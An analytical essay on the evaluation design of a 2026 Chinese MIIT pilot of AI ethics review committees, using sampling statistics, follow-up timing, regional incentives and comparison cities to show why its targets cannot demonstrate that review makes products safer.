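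Counting outputs is still reasonable, because nobody can observe a harm that didn't happen and most projects reviewed in the autumn of 2026 won't have users for months or years. MIIT could check by November whether a centre existed, but not whether it had made anyone safer. The targets are suitable for managing the work, but a closing report that lists them all as met won't show that ethics review is effective.

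### What three reviews without an error can show

Three re-examinations per province are also very few for judging the quality of reviews. An inspector could pick three committee decisions at random and find no errors even if errors were common. An error here means a decision that a competent reviewer with the same file would not have made.

If each decision has the same chance *p* of containing an error, the chance that all three are sound is (1 − *p*)³. The usual way to find the highest plausible error rate is to ask how large *p* could be before a result this good became a less than 5% chance:

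(1 − *p*)³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.63

The true error rate could therefore be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. If committees got 63 decisions in 100 wrong, an inspector who picked three would still find all of them sound about one time in twenty. When all *n* decisions checked are sound, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
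|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If eight regions each completed the minimum of three cases, the total would be 24. Pooling the cases to get a larger sample assumes that committees in all eight regions are equally good. If Shenzhen's committees were excellent and another city's were poor, the average would not accurately describe the committees in either city.

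The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks decisions at random from a much larger number, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the inspector recognises every error. The pilot's re-examinations don't meet these conditions. They cover only high-risk projects, and a province with more than three may send the experts its best files. Three cases from the same committee may also share the same mistake.

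Experts also miss errors. If the inspector notices only half of them, finding none in 30 decisions is compatible with an error rate as high as about 19%. Finding none in three decisions then sets no upper limit on the error rate, because even if all three were wrong, the inspector would miss every error one time in eight.

The experts re-examine only projects that a committee has approved, so they can find that a committee was too lenient but not that it rejected a useful project. A province that judged its committees only by re-examinations would therefore miss excessive caution, the mistake companies are most likely to complain about.

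### No time for a first follow-up

The six-month pilot is too short to show how approved projects turn out. A listed project's first follow-up is not due until six months after final approval, so even a project approved on 1 June, the pilot's opening day, would not have needed one until 1 December, the day after the scheduled end. The Hangzhou chatbot, approved in late July, need not have one until late January 2027. Cities could still have learned something about follow-ups by checking listed projects that committees had approved before June under the 2023 Measures.

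Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee that wrote the robot guideline, said in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘垠, 2026) that committees should get better at judging changing risks and following projects after approval. The guideline calls for a new risk assessment after a major technical update, new functions, greater autonomy or a change of use, and for another ethics review if necessary. Six months of mostly first reviews can't show whether committees follow up in this way.

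MIIT could repair most of the damage without extending the pilot. It could ask each city for a second report in the summer of 2027, covering only the projects approved during the pilot. By then, every listed project and many of the ordinary ones should have had a follow-up.

### Strong regions with a reason to report success

The pilot's regions have more AI companies, engineers and universities than most of China, so a procedure that works in Shanghai may fail in a province that struggles to find five experts. The pilot's failures are more likely than its successes to be repeated elsewhere. If Shanghai couldn't find enough independent experts for its re-examinations, a province with a much smaller AI industry would almost certainly struggle too.

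The rewards for strong performers also give the regions an incentive to look good. A city can do this without lying, by describing its best case at length and leaving out any company that gave up after waiting two months for a decision.

Comparing the pilot cities with cities outside the pilot would help with both problems. Hefei, Chongqing and Xi'an are good candidates if MIIT hasn't given them a zone since 2021, because they have substantial AI industries but would have had none of the pilot's extra support.

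Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of AI companies in both Nanjing and Hefei had access to a reviewer in May 2026, and that by November the share was 40% in Nanjing and 30% in Hefei. Hefei's share rose by 20 percentage points without the pilot, so the pilot's effect in Nanjing would be closer to 10 points than the 30 the city might report, provided that the two cities would otherwise have improved at the same pace. This comparison requires figures collected before the work began, and MIIT's plan, as SESEC describes it, doesn't mention a baseline survey.

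### The case for a test of procedure

SESEC calls the pilot's design a methodical way to test governance "before wider application". That is partly right, because most provinces have yet to build the institutions to carry out reviews and can learn from the pilot before they do. But companies outside the pilot already need reviews and can't wait for its results.

A small number of cases can reveal common faults, but it is weak evidence that rare ones don't exist. If an application form confuses one applicant in three, there is a 70% chance that it will confuse at least one of three applicants, and a 98% chance with ten. If a fault affects one case in 50, however, there is only a 38% chance that 24 cases will include an example.

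Many of the system's likely faults are common ones. A province will quickly discover whether its experts can finish in 30 days, whether its only service centre often has to withdraw because it has already reviewed the project, and whether companies can tell if their products are on the re-examination list. The province can fix any of these problems without a large sample. For example, if even one company receives contradictory instructions from the science and industry departments, the city hasn't settled who is in charge.

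Six months and a few dozen difficult cases are a sensible test of whether the procedure works at all. But a procedure that runs smoothly doesn't necessarily make good decisions, since a committee that approves everything within a week will cause very few procedural problems.

### The data a real evaluation would need

MIIT tracks reviews and re-examinations every month, so it already has some of the data an evaluation would need. Publishing the number of applications, approvals, requests for changes and refusals in each city would reveal no trade secrets. The requests for changes are probably the most useful of these, especially with a sentence on what each company had to change, because totals alone would not distinguish requests to reword a consent notice from requests to retrain a biased model.

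The time and cost of a review would show whether small companies can manage the system. Cities should count the wait from the day a company first submits its file, not the day the committee accepts it. They should publish the longest waits as well as the typical one, since a start-up with little money may not survive a delay that a large company would hardly notice. The cost includes any fees and the hours engineers spend on the application. For a company of thirty people, those hours may cost more than the fees.

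MIIT could test whether decisions depend on the project or on the committee by giving the same files to two committees that don't know each other's answers. A high rate of agreement can be misleading, because committees that approve most projects will often agree by chance. Suppose each committee approves 90 of 100 projects and they agree on 84. They would agree on about 82 if they picked their refusals at random. They refuse only two of the same projects, and each refuses eight that the other approves, so a company's chances would depend heavily on where it applied.

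Agreement between the committees doesn't prove that they are right, because both may overlook the same risk. MIIT could test for that by adding a few invented applications with known faults to the set, such as the 95%-accurate diagnostic system that misses every sick patient. The share of faults that reviewers caught would be the most direct measure of their skill, and MIIT could calculate it without waiting for a real patient to be harmed.

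Later incidents are the closest thing to evidence of harm, but they are the hardest to interpret. Someone has to connect a complaint about a product in 2028 with the project that a committee approved in 2026, possibly under a different name. Reviewed products may also have more reported incidents than others, because review is meant for riskier projects and the developers of reviewed products have promised to monitor them. A fair comparison would match reviewed companion chatbots with similar unreviewed ones and count incidents per million users. If the reviewed chatbots harmed users as often as the others, meeting all of the pilot's targets would be little evidence that review had made them safer.
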